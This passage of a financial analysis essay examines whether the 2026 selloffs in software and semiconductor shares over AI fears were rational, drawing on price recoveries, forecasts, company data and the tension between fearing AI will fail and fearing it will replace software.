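| Did the fall reverse? | Mostly not | Yes, with little news about the business |
| Did long-run forecasts follow prices down? | Yes | No |
| Did the shares that fell most later report the worst results? | Yes | No clear link |
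| Did slower-growing or seat-based companies fall further? | Yes | All fell much alike |

Software shares clearly recovered. 卜 reports that by early September a State Street fund of software shares had risen 45% from its February low and reached a record. But a rebound like this can also follow a correct bet. If software companies had a 26% chance of ruin in the spring, they would escape it about three times in four, and their shares would rise 35% once everyone knew they had. The software index rose by roughly that much.

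Nobody could have known this by October. The companies had reported only a few good quarters, and the data centres that might make AI coding a larger threat were not due until late 2027. If the danger justified cutting the price by a quarter in April, it should still have justified a good part of that cut in October. It is hard to defend both the April and October prices, though this does not show which was wrong.

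Recoveries have come much faster when the cause was a disappointing forecast. On 5 February 2016, LinkedIn lost 43% and the data software company Tableau lost 49% after weak figures, and Salesforce fell 13% alongside them. The selloff reversed within weeks. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) contrasts 2016, when investors doubted the price of software, with 2026, when they doubted whether customers would need it.

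The evidence from chip shares is mixed. Jose reports that the chip index was up 87.5% for the year on 6 October. That put it about 9% below its June record, so most of July's fall had reversed. The index then lost another 30% by 4 December, and two months is too short to judge whether it will recover.

Long-run forecasts for software are scarce. The figures that rose during the year were for 2026 earnings, and they tell us almost nothing about the 2030s. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the market for application software will grow 13% a year to $780 billion by 2030, with AI agents supplying more than 60% of it. Even with that growth, the sellers could be right about conventional software. If the growth runs from 2025, the market started at about $420 billion, and everything other than agents would come to less than $312 billion in 2030, a fall of at least a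 quarter. The forecast is good for Salesforce only if Salesforce sells the agents rather than a newcomer.

SemiAnalysis did cut its forecast of spending on AI processors after chip shares fell, by 28% for 2028 and 40% for 2030. If a company's cash fell in the same proportion and the loss was permanent, the formula would justify a share price fall of about 38%, close to the index's 35.5% loss. This is the best evidence that investors who sold chip shares were right to do so. It is weaker than it looks, because many companies in the index also sell chips for cars, phones and personal computers, and the forecasters were reading the same news as the investors.

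To check whether the hardest-hit companies later did worst, we would need each company's share-price fall and its results over several years. The cases so far are mixed. Tunguz listed Atlassian, which sells work-planning tools, among the biggest losers early in the year, when its shares had fallen 54%. By late August they were at their highest since July 2025. Okta, which checks the identity of users, had gained 86% for the year, and new products had grown from 5% to 30% of its bookings in a single quarter. Intuit and Monday.com shares stayed far down. In the private market, Airtable, whose product resembles an elaborate spreadsheet, sold for $2.25 billion after being valued at $11.7 billion in 2021, although its revenue was growing by about 20% a year. Most of these figures are later prices rather than business results, so they mainly test investors' opinions against those of other investors.

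Customer data give a better check on the story. *The Customer Is the Builder (2026)* looks for signs that American companies have stopped buying software. Software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while bought packages rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. Employment at software publishers in August 2026 was less than 2% below its peak. However, the national accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the figures will not change if the same developers build twice as much with AI.

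The companies' own numbers gave the sellers some support. Bain's *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped* (2026) put customer retention at around 90% or better in February, but found that revenue from existing customers was no longer boosting growth and that some vendors reported slower seat growth. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* cites an analysis attributing about 9 percentage points of the 14.7% growth expected in software spending for 2026 to price increases on existing software, so steady revenue can hide weak demand for some time.

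It is too early to tell whether the chip selloffs were foresight or panic. Broadcom held up far better than Nvidia in November, but Ehsan notes that Broadcom's next results were not due until 9 December. The evidence from October is mixed. McKeever's *Chip Stock Selloff Deepens in Asia, Extends to Europe and US* (2026) reports that chip shares fell in the middle of the month even though the manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML had beaten expectations. Two weeks later they fell on bad results from Intel and Amazon. According to Dow Jones' *Semiconductor Stocks Fall as Intel Earnings Trigger Broad Tech Selloff* (2026), Intel expected a long slowdown in sales of personal computers, mostly because memory chips had become so expensive. Micron, which sells those chips, fell 5.5% that morning. A slump in computer sales could eventually hurt Micron, but some investors seem to have sold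 chip shares as a category.

In Tunguz's data, growth predicted software companies' returns early in the year better than margins, profits or size. Companies growing by more than 20% were up for the year, and those growing more slowly were down. ServiceNow was an exception, with 21% growth and a 28% fall in its shares by early February. A higher discount rate alone would have hurt faster-growing companies more. When the rate rises from 9% to 10%, a company growing at 6% loses 25% of its value and one growing at 3% loses 14%. Investors were therefore marking down companies that already had trouble finding new customers, as someone worried about competition from AI should, and not only demanding a higher return on all software.

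The evidence on seats is weaker. MongoDB, which charges mainly by use, held up well early in the year, and infrastructure software later recovered more than software for business tasks. Both facts fit the fear about seats. But Salesforce and Atlassian depend on seats and still recovered strongly. A fair comparison would also have to separate the effect of how a company charges from the effect of how fast it grows.

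### Fearing useless AI and all-conquering AI at once

Early in 2026, investors were selling large cloud companies because their spending on AI might never pay off. The five biggest spenders planned to invest almost $700 billion that year. Investors were also selling software companies, because AI might replace their products. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, called this a paradox. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* argues that the two fears conflict, because AI tools that replace software on a large scale should earn enough to justify the data centres.

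An investor can hold both fears without contradiction, because share prices reflect several possible futures. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI ruins software companies, a 25% chance that AI disappoints and the data centres lose most of their value, and a 50% chance that both industries do fine. Software shares and cloud shares should both sell at a discount, even though the two disasters can't happen together. The prices would be inconsistent only if the chances they implied added up to more than 100%.

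The two disasters could also happen together, because AI might destroy a lot of software revenue while AI companies collect only a little of it. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that up to $500 billion of software revenue could be at risk over time. If fierce competition between AI laboratories meant that customers paid only a tenth as much for the replacement, AI companies would gain $50 billion a year, a poor return on $700 billion of yearly investment. Customers would keep the other $450 billion. Something similar happened to the companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. The internet took business from newspapers and shops as promised, but many of the cable's owners still went bankrupt.

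Arya's argument is stronger against investors who believed the disasters would happen in full. If AI companies could charge nearly as much as software companies had, the data centres would look like better investments the more software AI replaced.

The two fears mostly affected chip and software shares at different times. Chip shares rose sharply in the first half of the year while software was down, and software recovered in the summer after chips had turned. A change in one belief, about how much AI would do, could explain both moves. The evidence had also become more consistent by December, since OpenAI's flat revenue was bad news for chip makers and, if anything, reassuring for the software companies OpenAI was supposed to replace.

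### Whether chip shares were correcting an earlier story

The chip index had more than doubled by June, so the autumn fall has to be judged against that rise. If investors started the year expecting long-run growth of 5%, and nothing else changed, then under the price formula they expected about 7.1% at the peak and 6% at the end of November, so they were still more optimistic about chips than in January. The 35.5% fall required a cut of only about one percentage point in expected growth, half as much as in the earlier table, because prices react more strongly when expected growth is high.

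Chip makers' profits also grew in 2026, so part of the rise in their shares can be explained without a change in long-run expectations. Even so, judging by the figures, the rise in the first half of the year seems as hard to explain as the fall in the second. Anyone who says that a frightening story pushed chip shares too low in November has to explain why a hopeful one had not pushed them too high in June.

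A steep rise alone was not reason enough to sell. In their 2019 paper *Bubbles for Fama*, Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied industries whose share prices had soared. A crash was considerably more likely after a sharp rise, but returns were not unusually low on average, because some industries kept rising. Features of the rise, such as volatility and the number of new shares issued, helped distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't.

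Pástor and Veronesi's model produces the same boom and bust without investors making a mistake in either, and rising bond yields in November fit the higher discount rate in the model. The rest of the news fits less well. In the model, prices fall because the technology has proved itself and the whole economy is about to depend on it, but chip investors in the autumn worried that customers would not pay enough for AI to justify the data centres.
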